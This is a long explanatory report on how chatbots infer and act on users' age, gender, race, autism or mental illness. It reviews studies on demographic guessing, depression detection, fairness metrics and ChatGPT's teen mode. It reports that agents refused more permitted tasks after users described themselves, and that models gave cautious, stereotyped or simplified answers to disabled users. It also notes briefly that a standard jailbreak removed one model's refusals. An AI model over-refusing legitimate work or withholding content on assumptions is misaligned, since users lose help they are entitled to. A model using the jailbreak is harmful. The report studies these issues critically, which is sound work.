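| | 45 and over | 59 | 0% |

Llama misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men (46%), but only 56 of the 697 men as women (8%). It correctly identified 46% of the women from the first quarter of their messages and only 50% from all of them. In the oldest group, it correctly identified one person halfway through the message histories and nobody by the end.

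Llama seems to miss older users because of a problem with the model itself, not because of how older people talk to ChatGPT. Among 212 Indian participants who also donated their Google and YouTube histories, Llama identified none of the 18 people aged 45 or over from their ChatGPT messages, their searches on either site or the videos they had watched. The evidence is limited because the group was so small.

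Llama misplaced about a quarter of the Nigerian users and nearly half of the Pakistani ones, often identifying them as American or British. In one passage, the paper describes all of them as mistaken for Americans or Britons. That can't be right, because Llama misplaced 140 people from the two countries but named the United States or the United Kingdom only 113 times in the whole sample. It also placed about 60 people from the other three countries in India.

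To find out why, Zaman and Garimella analyzed 600 of Llama's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. Llama inferred that users were male from technical topics, Western from technical skill, American from fluent English, and young from contemporary interests. For example, it placed users over 45 who discussed 3D modeling software in younger age brackets. The pattern resembles the one in the miso soup experiments, but these messages came from real people.

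I would treat this explanation with some caution, because a model's stated reasons can differ from whatever produced its answer. The stereotype about technical skill also doesn't easily explain why Llama located Indian users correctly 95% of the time, since many of them presumably write code too. The error rates don't depend on the explanation, but they come from one model and from crowdworkers who were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than most people in their countries.

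### Exposed or misattributed

Zaman and Garimella argue that such guesses harm people by exposing those who fit the model's assumptions and misidentifying those who don't. If a young Indian man asks about Linux, deleting every message that states his age and gender may not hide either fact. A Pakistani woman who asks the same questions in fluent English may be taken for an American man, and anything a company tailors to that guess will suit someone else.

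The same person can suffer both, because the model might get her age right and her gender wrong. People can also be exposed without matching a stereotype, as the Brazilians were by their language. The study didn't measure what happened to anyone as a result of a guess, so the harms are an argument from the error pattern. (The privacy side of that argument comes up again in a later section.)

For a chatbot that adapts its behavior, misattribution may matter more. Suppose the widow who can't sleep is 68 and has spent the past year asking ChatGPT about photo-editing software. If the model infers that she is 30, its advice about sleeping tablets may be wrong for her age, and she has no reason to correct an assumption she can't see.

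### When the signs of depression differ

Llama's errors came partly from what it associated with each group. A detector can also fail because the sign it looks for appears in one group but not another. Evidence of this predates most research on chatbots. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied 868 American Facebook users, half of them Black and half White. The two halves were similar in age and gender. Participants shared their status updates and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

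Psychologists had long associated depression with frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". These words became more common as depression scores rose among the White participants, but not among the Black participants. The same was true of five themes in the posts, including worthlessness and feeling like an outsider.

The researchers then trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. These are the correlations between predicted and actual depression scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

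| Model trained on | White users | Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in scores, and 0.13 means less than 2%. Training on the neglected group, the usual remedy for such a gap, made no difference here. Even the model trained on Black users' posts did better on White users. In Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, Rai suggests that models may need more data to learn the patterns in Black users' language, or that Black users may not show signs of depression on social media at all.

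*Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024), a reply in the same journal, proposed that the gap was due to the setting. Facebook posts are public, and people who already face prejudice have more reason not to reveal a mental illness there. They might write more openly to a chatbot, which they expect to judge them less. Newer language models might also understand Black users' writing better, because they were probably trained on more of it. De Freitas offered no new data, but the explanation could be tested by checking whether the gap shrinks in private conversations.

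### What private conversations add

Later studies of private conversations have not tested that prediction. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) linked 187,093 conversations from 766 people to their scores on a version of the same questionnaire that omits the question about suicidal thoughts. About a quarter of the participants scored 10 or more, the usual cutoff for moderate depression. The best classifier found 49% of them, and 34% of the people it flagged had scored 10 or more, compared with 25% if people were flagged at random. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that the signal was too weak for screening.

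That classifier worked from the kinds of words people used. Participants above the cutoff wrote "I", "me" and "my" more often than the rest, about 31 times per thousand words compared with 25. But 71% of the sample was White, so a detector trained on it could learn to rely on these pronouns, which Rai and colleagues found uninformative for Black users. Only 12 Black participants scored above the cutoff, too few to tell whether it would, since detecting one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity for that group by eight percentage points.

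A detector did much better in an app where people come to talk about their mental health. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), Tieleman, Bell and colleagues trained a model to estimate PHQ-9 scores from users' first week of conversation with Ash, a mental health chatbot. On 422 users who were not in the training data, it had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 64%. This supports De Freitas's point that some settings reveal more than others. All the researchers work for Ash's developer, Slingshot AI, and own shares in it.

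The model's positive predictive value was 91%, but about 80% of the test users were above the cutoff, so flagging everyone would have been right 80% of the time. If only 10% of users were above the cutoff and the error rates stayed the same, the value would fall to 22%. The model was least accurate for people with few symptoms, placing only one of 29 in the correct severity band and rating ten as moderately depressed or worse. The main text reports no results by race or gender, though it says they are needed before anyone uses such a model to screen whole populations.

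*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compared groups using transcripts of clinical interviews rather than chats. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, shown one labeled example first, identified 81% of the depressed women and 74% of the depressed men. That 7-point gap is half the 14-point gap of an older language model. Racial gaps persisted, and neither more examples nor an instruction to treat everyone equally reduced them effectively. However, only nine African American and three Hispanic participants had depression, so missing one depressed Hispanic participant lowers the share identified in that group by 33 points. These samples are too small to show whether newer models have closed the gap that Rai and colleagues found.

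### Equal error rates, unequal reliability

Suppose a developer solves all of this and builds a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% in every group. Its flags can still be much less reliable for some groups than for others. Take two groups of 10,000 users, with 10% of the first at risk and 2% of the second:

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk | 1,000 | 200 |
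| Correct flags | 800 | 160 |
| False flags | 450 | 490 |
| Share of users flagged | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 25% |

The error rates are identical, so the whole difference comes from the base rates, as in the earlier examples.

Whether this detector is fair depends on the definition of fairness. It satisfies equalized odds, which requires the same sensitivity and specificity in every group, but not predictive parity, which requires the same positive predictive value, or demographic parity, which requires the same share of users to be flagged.

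No adjustment can satisfy the first two definitions at once if the base rates differ and the detector makes some false flags. To see why, call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the positive predictive value V. The false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity, must then equal

s × b / (1 − b) × (1 − V) / V

If a detector has the same sensitivity in two groups, and the same share of its flags are correct in each, its false positive rates must differ when the share of people at risk differs. For 64% of flags in the second group to be correct without losing sensitivity, the detector would have to wrongly flag 0.9% of the people who are not at risk, instead of 5%. Raising the threshold for that group would reduce false flags, but the detector would also miss more people who are at risk.

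Whether Llama's guesses about gender count as fair depends on the definition of fairness. Of the users it classified as men, 79% were men, and of those it classified as women, 76% were women, which is almost fair by predictive parity. But it correctly identified 89% of the men and only half of the women. A company could make these results look even-handed by publishing only the first two figures.

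Even a criterion's name can be misleading. Junias and colleagues report a score for "equalized odds" that compares only sensitivities, so a model that wrongly flagged far more healthy women than healthy men could still get a perfect score. The best criterion, like the best threshold, depends on what a flag triggers. If it triggers an alert to a parent, for instance, the parent needs to know how likely the alert is to be right.

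### What outsiders would need to check

A provider could let outsiders apply any of these definitions by publishing four counts for each group at the threshold it uses: correct flags, false flags, group members missed, and non-members left alone. It would also have to say how it decided who was really at risk. It would need to assess a sample of unflagged users too, for example with a questionnaire, because reviewing only flagged accounts can't show how many people the system missed.

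Estimating a sensitivity of around 80% to within five points either way would take a sample with about 250 at-risk people in each group. If 0.15% of users are at risk, the share that OpenAI reported for signs of suicidal planning, a random sample would need roughly 167,000 users per group. The provider could assess fewer by sampling users with high scores more heavily and correcting for that afterwards.

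An audit would also require data on who belongs to which group. Inferring this from conversations would take little effort, but it could hide the problem the audit is meant to find. For example, a detector might find 80% of distressed men and 60% of distressed women, and an auditor might sort the users by Llama's guesses about gender. If those guesses were as accurate as in Zaman and Garimella's sample, and the errors were unrelated to distress, the measured detection rates would be about 76% for "men" and 65% for "women". The measured gap would be 11 points instead of 20 because so many women would be counted as men.

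Asking people avoids this but requires collecting more sensitive information. Zaman and Garimella paired donated histories with a survey. Outside researchers could audit a detector the same way if users' downloaded histories also included the flags on their accounts.

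## How does a chatbot treat people who say they are autistic or have a mental illness?

Even a correct label can lead to worse answers. Several research teams have told language models that a user is autistic, disabled or mentally ill, then compared the answers with those the same models gave without that information. Because the models were given the label, misclassification can't explain the differences.

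A chatbot that wrongly infers that a user is autistic could treat them the same way as someone who said they were. If its memory contains the note "user is autistic", the note doesn't show whether the user said so or the chatbot guessed wrongly in an earlier conversation. An impression formed within a single conversation may influence the chatbot's responses less than a plain statement from the user. It is unclear how often chatbots wrongly infer autism, because their accuracy at detecting it is largely unmeasured.

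### Advice to autistic users

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how social advice changes when a user mentions autism. They collected 12 stereotypes from earlier research, including that autistic people are introverted, obsessive, dangerous or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options, and six language models turned it into 120 versions. In one original dilemma, a user who is drained after a long day must choose between going out for drinks to bond with coworkers and declining in order to rest.

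The same six models then answered every version ten times under each of four conditions: the user said nothing about themselves, said they were autistic, claimed the stereotypical trait (such as being introverted), or claimed its opposite. This produced about 345,000 answers. The two trait conditions checked the dilemmas, because a dilemma can't reveal a stereotype about introversion if calling yourself introverted doesn't change the advice. The stated traits significantly changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, and mentioning autism did so in 36.

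Of those 36 significant changes, 22 involved four stereotypes, and in these cases the advice generally became more cautious. Models more often told autistic users to decline invitations, avoid confrontations, stick with familiar choices and stay home instead of going on a date. For example, Llama 4 Scout recommended staying home in 69% of its answers about dating when the user mentioned autism, and in 49% when the user did not. Mentioning autism made little difference to advice about telling the truth, attempting a hard problem or pointing out a colleague's mistake.

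The largest changes were in the dilemmas about invitations. These are the shares of answers that recommended declining:

| Model | Nothing mentioned | User is autistic | User is introverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% | 74% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 61% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 77% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 84% | 50% |
| Qwen3 235B | 44% | 75% | 55% |

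Wohn and colleagues measured each change as a share of the larger of the two percentages:

gap = |P(autistic) − P(nothing mentioned)| / max(P(autistic), P(nothing mentioned))

Claude told autistic users to decline about as often as the other models did on average, but it rarely gave anyone else that advice, so it had the largest gap, at 0.79.

More surprisingly, five of the six models recommended declining more often to autistic users than to users who called themselves introverted, shy or antisocial (last column of the table). If the models had simply assumed that autistic people are introverted, mentioning autism should have had at most about the same effect as mentioning introversion.

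The advice about confrontation also departs from a simple stereotype. DeepSeek was more likely to recommend confronting someone when users called themselves dangerous or threatening than when they called themselves calm or safe (69% against 62%). But when users mentioned autism, it became less likely to do so (57%, down from 67%). The researchers also checked whether mentioning autism changed the advice most in the same scenarios where the stereotypical trait did. The average correlation for each model was low, between 0.01 and 0.33. The researchers suggest that the models were also being cautious in general, or telling autistic users what they assumed those users wanted to hear.

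The count of 36 probably overstates how many effects are reliable. The statistical test treated all 1,200 answers in each condition as independent, although they came from only 120 scenarios. This matters little for a jump from 16% to 74%, but some of the smaller differences might disappear under a stricter test.

The comparison also lacks a neutral attribute. The prompt for autistic users began with "I have the following attribute", which few people would write, and the control prompt mentioned no attribute. That opening might reasonably suggest that the user wants the attribute to affect the answer. Testing the same dilemmas with "I am left-handed" would show how much of the change comes from mentioning any attribute.

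### What autistic people thought of it

Wohn and colleagues showed some of the results to 11 formally diagnosed autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. The interviewer was also autistic and told them so. Participants looked at charts of how disclosing autism had changed the models' recommendations, and compared full replies to the same question with and without the disclosure.

Some participants found the caution helpful. One woman said she would rather not be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout", and another thought such advice might make her more confident in her own decisions. Others felt it would hold people back. One man described the advice as telling him to blend in and conceal himself. "It's not helping you be you," he said. When a model discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, one participant was furious and another thought the advice made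 some sense. The same person could welcome caution in one situation and find it patronizing in another.

Participants agreed more about style. Many liked that the replies to autistic users were more specific and suggested concrete actions, though some found the tone cold or clinical. The paper takes its title from one man's complaint that a reply seemed meant for Spock, the unemotional alien in *Star Trek*. Most participants, including some of the harshest critics, said they would still mention autism if they asked a chatbot for personal advice, and only one said he wouldn't.

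Reading a model's explanation often made participants view its advice more favorably. One woman had assumed from a chart that the reasoning was condescending, then found that the explanation took the autistic person's comfort into account. But the model had to give its decision before its explanation, so the explanation may only have justified a choice already made. A considerate explanation can make people more willing to accept a stereotype without improving the advice.

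These interviews can't show what share of autistic people would want the cautious advice, because there were only 11 participants and the researchers picked the examples. The participants also judged advice to an imaginary person, and might have felt differently about an invitation they had actually received.

### When the user mentions a mental health condition

A chatbot can also treat people differently by refusing to help them. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested this with agents, language models that use tools such as web search to carry out multi-step tasks. The 176 tasks came from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will do harmful work, and each task had a harmful and a harmless version.

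The agents received each task in one of three ways:

- with no information about the user
- after a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, movies and occasional travel
- after the same biography with one more sentence, "I have a mental health condition."

The wording of the task itself stayed the same. The table shows how often each model refused:

| Model | Harmless: no biography | Harmless: biography | Harmless: with condition | Harmful: no biography | Harmful: biography | Harmful: with condition |
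|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 38% | 46% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 28% | 32% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 13% | 16% | 87% | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 15% | 16% | 49% | 53% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 1% | 1% | 44% | 50% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 2% | 2% | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 1% | 35% | 38% | 43% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 48% | 57% | 62% |

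(The paper's text gives GPT-5 mini an 11.4% refusal rate on harmless tasks with no biography, but its detailed results only add up if the figure is 1.1%.)

Refusing more often can make an agent safer, but it can also lead to over-refusal, where the agent declines harmless requests. This trade-off varied greatly between models. When given the biography and the condition, DeepSeek refused 25 more harmful tasks than it did with no biography, and one fewer harmless task. Opus had already refused nearly all the harmful tasks without a biography, so it had little room to become safer. It refused only two more harmful tasks but 32 more harmless ones, and its average score for completing the harmless tasks fell from 59.5% to 44.6%.

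However, of the 32 extra harmless tasks that Opus refused, 18 came from adding the plain biography and only 14 from adding the condition. Yildirim tested eight models, which makes it more likely that at least one would show an apparent effect by chance. After a correction for this, adding the condition had no statistically reliable effect on any model's refusals of harmless or harmful tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some agents become more cautious when users say anything about themselves than that they discriminate against people with a mental illness.

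Yildirim also tested three of the models with "a chronic health condition" or "a physical disability" in place of the mental health condition. On harmless tasks, only the mental health condition significantly lowered completion scores relative to the plain biography, and only for DeepSeek and Sonnet. Those two drops were not significant in the main analysis, which corrected for eight models instead of three. Most direct comparisons between the conditions showed no reliable difference, so it is uncertain whether mentioning a mental health condition has a different effect from mentioning the other two.

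Yildirim doesn't claim that stigma caused the refusals. A model might treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and apply stricter rules, or a separate safety filter might react to the words "mental health". The biography might also distract the model from the task. Any extra protection was easy to remove. When Yildirim added a standard jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to ignore ethical concerns, DeepSeek stopped refusing harmful tasks altogether, whatever the user had said about themselves.

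### Accommodation or stereotype?

An accommodation changes how a chatbot helps so that a person can get what they came for, while a stereotype changes what they get because of an assumption about people like them. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a blind user who relies on a screen reader, software that reads text aloud, asked about the Higgs boson. One model left out nearly all the equations it had included for a user who mentioned no disability, and wrote about an "invisible medium" and a "ripple" instead. Screen readers can read equations aloud if the formatting is right, so an accommodation would have changed the formatting and kept the equations.

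A person's reason for disclosing a disability can help distinguish a reply that accommodates them from one that assumes what they need. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) points out that people often disclose a disability to obtain access, not to express an identity. Someone who writes "I'm autistic, so please tell me exactly what to say" has explained what they need, and a chatbot can accommodate them by giving exact wording. The need is unclear when someone writes "I'm autistic. Should I go for drinks with my coworkers?" They may want permission to stay home because noisy bars exhaust them, or they may be lonely and want help getting through the evening. A model that recommends staying home without asking has assumed their reason for mentioning autism.

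Users who tell a chatbot they are autistic presumably have a reason, so ignoring what they said completely would be odd. If after-work drinks tire autistic people more than others on average, it might be reasonable for a chatbot to suggest somewhat more often that autistic users decline an invitation, though a group average can't show what suits one person.

A practical test of an adaptation is whether the person would endorse it after seeing the answers with and without it. This test allows two autistic users to want different things, but the result depends on who is asked. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of chatbot refusals in mental health conversations, found that many users considered generic referrals to other help dismissive or inaccessible, while mental health professionals generally supported referring people to human care. A professional's approval therefore can't replace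 the user's, though a user in a crisis may reject a referral they need.

Neither of the two main experiments can reliably distinguish accommodation from stereotyping. Wohn and colleagues measured how much the advice changed, but there is no correct rate of declining invitations to compare it with. Their design also made the models choose between two options, which ruled out some of the best accommodations. The models could only say whether to go, whereas a friend might suggest going for an hour, sitting somewhere quiet and leaving when it gets too much.

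The harm is easier to recognize in Yildirim's experiment than in the autism study. Refusing a harmless task doesn't meet any obvious need that comes with a mental health condition, so it is hard to describe as an accommodation. But the evidence that the condition itself caused those refusals is weak. The autism study provides strong evidence that the disclosure changed the advice, but there is no agreement on whether the change was bad.

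A better experiment would start with autistic people's own dilemmas. Participants would write down what they needed from the advice, then choose between two replies without knowing which model had information about their autism. A third reply could come from a model given only a specific need, such as "loud places exhaust me". If participants preferred that reply to the one based on the diagnosis, the diagnosis probably added assumptions they didn't want. A follow-up a month later would show whether those who followed the cautious advice were glad they had.

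### How often does an answer lose its content?

Upadhyay and colleagues tried to measure how often chatbots give less technical detail to users who disclose a disability. They gave five freely downloadable models 500 questions from ten subjects, repeating each question with 26 different disability disclosures. Some disclosures came directly before the question, and others in an earlier message. They compared each answer with the answer to the same question without a disclosure.

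Their index of lost content combines four measures. The largest part, with a weight of 45%, is the loss of mathematical notation:

loss = max(0, 1 − D(disclosure) / D(control))

where D is the amount of notation relative to the length of the answer. If the notation falls by half, the loss is 0.5. The index also counts missing technical statements (30%), specialist terms (15%) and words such as "therefore" that mark reasoning (10%). It averaged 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was highest in physics and mathematics.

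That average is hard to interpret because the index can't go below zero. If an answer gains notation after a disclosure, the loss is recorded as 0 and doesn't offset losses elsewhere. Even two answers to the same question would differ by chance and produce a positive score. The 0.34 therefore includes some of this ordinary variation, and only the amount above it could be due to disability.

A standard readability formula avoids this problem because its score can move in either direction. By this measure, answers after a disclosure were easier by 0.86 of a school grade on average, which is evidence of some simplification, though much less than in the Higgs example. Upadhyay and colleagues also found that disclosures of autism, ADHD or dyslexia led to a more patronizing tone than disclosures of sensory or physical disabilities, with no reliable difference in lost content. They treat this comparison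 cautiously because some of the messages about cognitive conditions asked for plain or structured language, so a simpler style could be what those users requested.

### Do newer models do the same?

The six models in the autism study date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much more capable ones. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on current models, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's 74% isn't a reliable estimate for today's Claude. The mental health study tested newer agents, but those have successors too. Upadhyay and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 also lost technical content in an exploratory test, though the problem with their index would affect that test too.

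*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) is the closest test of newer models on neurodivergence, though it covers different questions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 24 questions with no user profile, with a profile of a user who had autism, ADHD, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD, and with a profile plus instructions on how to adapt. Some questions invited the model to recommend masking, which means hiding autistic or similar traits to seem "normal". Research has linked masking to poorer mental health.

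When given only a profile, the models used more headings and far fewer hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". This resembles the direct style that many of Wohn and colleagues' participants liked. But the profiles also listed the user's communication preferences, so the models may have been following those rather than making assumptions from the diagnosis.

A profile identifying the user as autistic did little on its own to change how strongly the models encouraged masking, which means hiding autistic traits. On a scale from 0 to 4, where higher scores are worse, Claude's score went from 0.56 to 0.58 and GPT-5's from 0.78 to 0.76. Adding instructions not to recommend imitating neurotypical behavior reduced the scores to 0.31 for Claude and 0.50 for GPT-5.

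Gupta and Buryi also used two AI judges to score whether the answers stereotyped or infantilized the user, but the judges' scores agreed no better than chance. A developer who checks for stereotyping this way could therefore get a different result just by changing the judge.

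## What does a wrong classification cost, and when is it worth acting on a guess?

Suppose ChatGPT mistakenly moves a 34-year-old novelist into its teen version, perhaps because she writes late at night and keeps asking about the school where her book is set. Her account stays active and her real date of birth is still on file, but ChatGPT no longer does some of what she used it for.

OpenAI says the teen version reduces graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Its rules for under-18s forbid first-person violent role play even when it isn't graphic, so she can't have ChatGPT play the kidnapper while she tries out the heroine's replies. In practice, the love scenes might be blocked more consistently than the kidnapping. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT for Teens refused every prompt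 for romantic or sexual role play, but it sometimes said it wouldn't play a violent scene and then played it in the next sentence.

Other changes would hardly bother her. The testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. A misclassified university student would often get a suggestion to use Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers, but ChatGPT still did the homework in all 80 test runs. Misclassified adults also stop seeing ads. Misclassification is mostly a problem for people whose work or private life involves what the restricted mode removes.

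### Getting out again

The novelist learns of the change by email and can reverse it by verifying her age through Persona, an outside company. When OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026, it promised that wrongly placed users would "always have a fast, simple way" to do this. The promise on its current help page is narrower. The novelist can verify at any time because ChatGPT moved her out of the adult version. An adult who landed in the teen version another way, such as by mistyping their birth year at sign-up, has to check whether their account offers verification, and some accounts don't. A fault in the mobile apps also shows the option to people who can't use it.

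Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. The ID must be valid and show a full name, a date of birth and a photo, though the user may cover the ID number. OpenAI says people without a camera can use another device, and anyone who can't take a selfie can use an ID. OpenAI's page describes no method for a person who can do neither, such as someone who has lost their documents and can't hold a phone steady. It gives only an email address for questions and objections.

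The selfie check can also be wrong. Persona sends OpenAI either a date of birth or an age prediction, so a user who submits only a selfie may be replacing a guess based on her habits with one based on her face. Both could misclassify a young-looking adult as a minor, and she would then need an ID.

Other people could complete the check but refuse to. TechRadar quotes one user who would rather cancel the subscription and delete the account than send a selfie. OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or ID and that Persona, a separate company, deletes them within seven days. This limits the risk, but the user still has to trust Persona with an image of her face to correct OpenAI's mistake. Biometric Update, a trade publication, described this as an appeals process that relies on selfie biometrics.

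Some kinds of evidence are less intrusive. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, collected complaints in November 2025, during an earlier stage of the rollout. One subscriber asked why paying by credit card hadn't proved their age. Another replied to OpenAI's email that their Google account was more than 18 years old, and reported that OpenAI corrected the age manually without asking for ID.

We can't estimate the missing error rate for adults from these individual reports. Hundreds of readers upvoted one complaint thread about the policy, but we don't know how many of them ChatGPT had flagged. Adults who verify their age in a minute have little reason to post about it, and those who never notice the change can't report it.

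How much harm a wrong flag does also depends on how it can be reversed. An adult who can verify her age can choose whichever she minds less, the check or the restrictions, but one who can't is restricted for as long as the prediction stands. A developer that assumes everyone can verify with a selfie will underestimate that harm.

### Switching models in the middle of a conversation

The teen label can change an account for months, while routing can change a single reply. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI chose them because, in its tests, they applied safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

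Subscribers noticed the switching later that month. Many had picked one model and were getting replies from another. According to Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, they couldn't turn this off or easily tell when it happened. One wrote, "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance."

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, responded that the system switches models for individual messages, that the change is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. But he also described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder noted is broader than acute distress. The difference changes what counts as an error. If a woman writes calmly about her mother's funeral, switching her to another model is a false positive if the trigger is acute distress,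 but correct if it is any sensitive and emotional topic.

Turley's reply addressed how long a switch lasts but not whether an adult may refuse it. The answer about duration is also less reassuring for users who keep writing about an emotional subject, because a router that reacts to one message will probably react to the next. The novelist, or a widow who writes about her husband every night, could spend most of a conversation with a model she didn't choose.

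Two posts on OpenAI's user forum describe being switched to a different model. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user complains that symbolic and emotionally intense writing triggered a switch to GPT-5, whose prose seemed more filtered and less spontaneous. In *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, a user credits a chatbot with saving their life twice. When they tried to confide in it again, the new model gave them the numbers of helplines they had already called and found cold. The router may have been right about this user's distress, but the reply still drove them away. Nobody has verified either account, and the second user's attachment to the chatbot may be the kind of reliance OpenAI was trying to reduce.

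OpenAI soon began sending the messages to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster, if users had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Later in October, OpenAI reported that an update to its default model had reduced replies that fell short of its own standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. This is some evidence of benefit, but from training the model rather than from the router, and it measures the quality of replies rather than how users fared. It also weakens the argument for switching people who had chosen the default model, because they gain less from a switch as that model gets better at handling distress.

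### The cost of missing someone

An adult mistakenly restricted as a teenager can usually reverse the error with a selfie, but missing a teenager at risk could end in a death. Fowler counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fueled users' delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide. These are allegations, but they explain why OpenAI would rather restrict an adult than miss a teenager.

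A teenager whom ChatGPT treats as an adult loses the limits on role play and the chance of a parental alert, and she can receive personalized ads. The misclassification causes only the harm that the teen version would have prevented. If both versions would have given her the same poor answer about self-harm, the misclassification made no difference to that answer.

It is uncertain how much harm the teen version prevents. In Common Sense Media's before-and-after tests, the share of replies with urgent wording such as "right now" or "call 911" fell from 88% to 78% when the prompt called for a crisis resource. Both rounds used teen accounts, so the comparison doesn't measure how much protection a teenager loses in the adult version.

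### When recognizing the child isn't enough

Safety tests for chatbots often score a refusal as a success. To examine whether that is right, Cha, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who work with vulnerable children, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, for *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026). Each practitioner read two or three messages from an invented child, with two real chatbot replies to each, and judged whether the replies would leave the child better off, worse off or about the same. The team based its 12 scenarios on documented cases of harm, including child abuse and deaths linked to social media.

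Several practitioners thought a refusal could itself do harm. One described a child who has heard all their life that they have nobody to lean on. If that child finally asks for support and gets none, the refusal confirms that asking is pointless. Another said a chatbot should at least leave the child with another way to get through the next moments.

They also criticized advice given before any attempt to understand the situation. In a scenario about a child without enough food, a chatbot recommended talking to a parent. One practitioner pointed out that if the family is short of food because the parent is addicted to drugs, that conversation could make things worse at home. In response to a child who wanted to run away, a chatbot recommended finding a place with safe housing and food, which a young child has no means of doing.

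Correct information could also fail to get a child help. A girl who doesn't regard her relationship with an adult as abuse is unlikely to call a helpline with "sexual assault" in its name. One practitioner worried that telling children that school staff must report abuse would scare them out of speaking to a teacher.

In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot suggested gifts. The user had stated both ages, so even a perfect age classifier would not have helped. The chatbot needed to recognize that the two ages together suggested possible abuse.

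Most of the practitioners wanted chatbots to gather context and ask questions before answering. Some were alarmed that a chatbot would supply dangerous information, while one found this hard to judge because a child could find the same information on Google. Some wanted replies to name nearby clinics, but another was uneasy about a chatbot asking children where they live.

The study can't show how often chatbots make these mistakes, because Cha and colleagues chose pairs of replies for their differences in length, refusal and referral to outside help. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the replies come from models more than a year old. The practitioners were also predicting how a child would react to a single exchange. But their objection to treating refusal as automatically safe doesn't depend on how often chatbots refuse.

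### How sure does a chatbot need to be?

The two costs can be combined into a rule for when to act. Let p be the probability that a user belongs to the group. C_FP is the harm of acting on someone outside it (a false positive), and C_FN is the harm of failing to act on someone inside it (a false negative), counting only harm that acting would have prevented. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is better when

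p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. The practitioners' complaint about refusal also fits the formula. If refusing does nothing for the child, a miss does no additional harm (C_FN is zero) and the threshold is 100%, so better detection can't make refusal worthwhile.

Take the widow who can't sleep, with the suicide-risk score of 0.2 that a system might have given her, and assume that the score is an accurate probability. The costs below are invented:

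| Response | C_FP | C_FN | Threshold | Act at 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline banner | 1 | 49 | 2% | Yes |
| Withhold information about sleeping tablets | 30 | 45 | 40% | No |
| Send the police | 300 | 200 | 60% | No |

The same score justifies the banner but neither of the other responses. C_FN differs from row to row because each response would prevent a different amount of harm. Someone with different values could use other numbers and get a different answer, but they would have to say how bad they think a needless police visit is.

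A developer therefore needs a threshold for each response, which is difficult with a restricted mode because one label triggers many changes. A needless break reminder barely inconveniences an adult, so the chatbot could show one even at a low probability that the user is under 18. Taking away the novelist's role play does more harm and should require stronger evidence. If both depend on the same label, its threshold will be too strict for the reminder or too loose for the role-play restriction.

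By the same rule, a threshold of t implies that the developer considers a miss (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. Restricting accounts at a 20% probability that the user is a minor would mean treating a missed minor as four times as bad as a restricted adult. If OpenAI published its age threshold, outsiders could calculate this ratio and argue about it.

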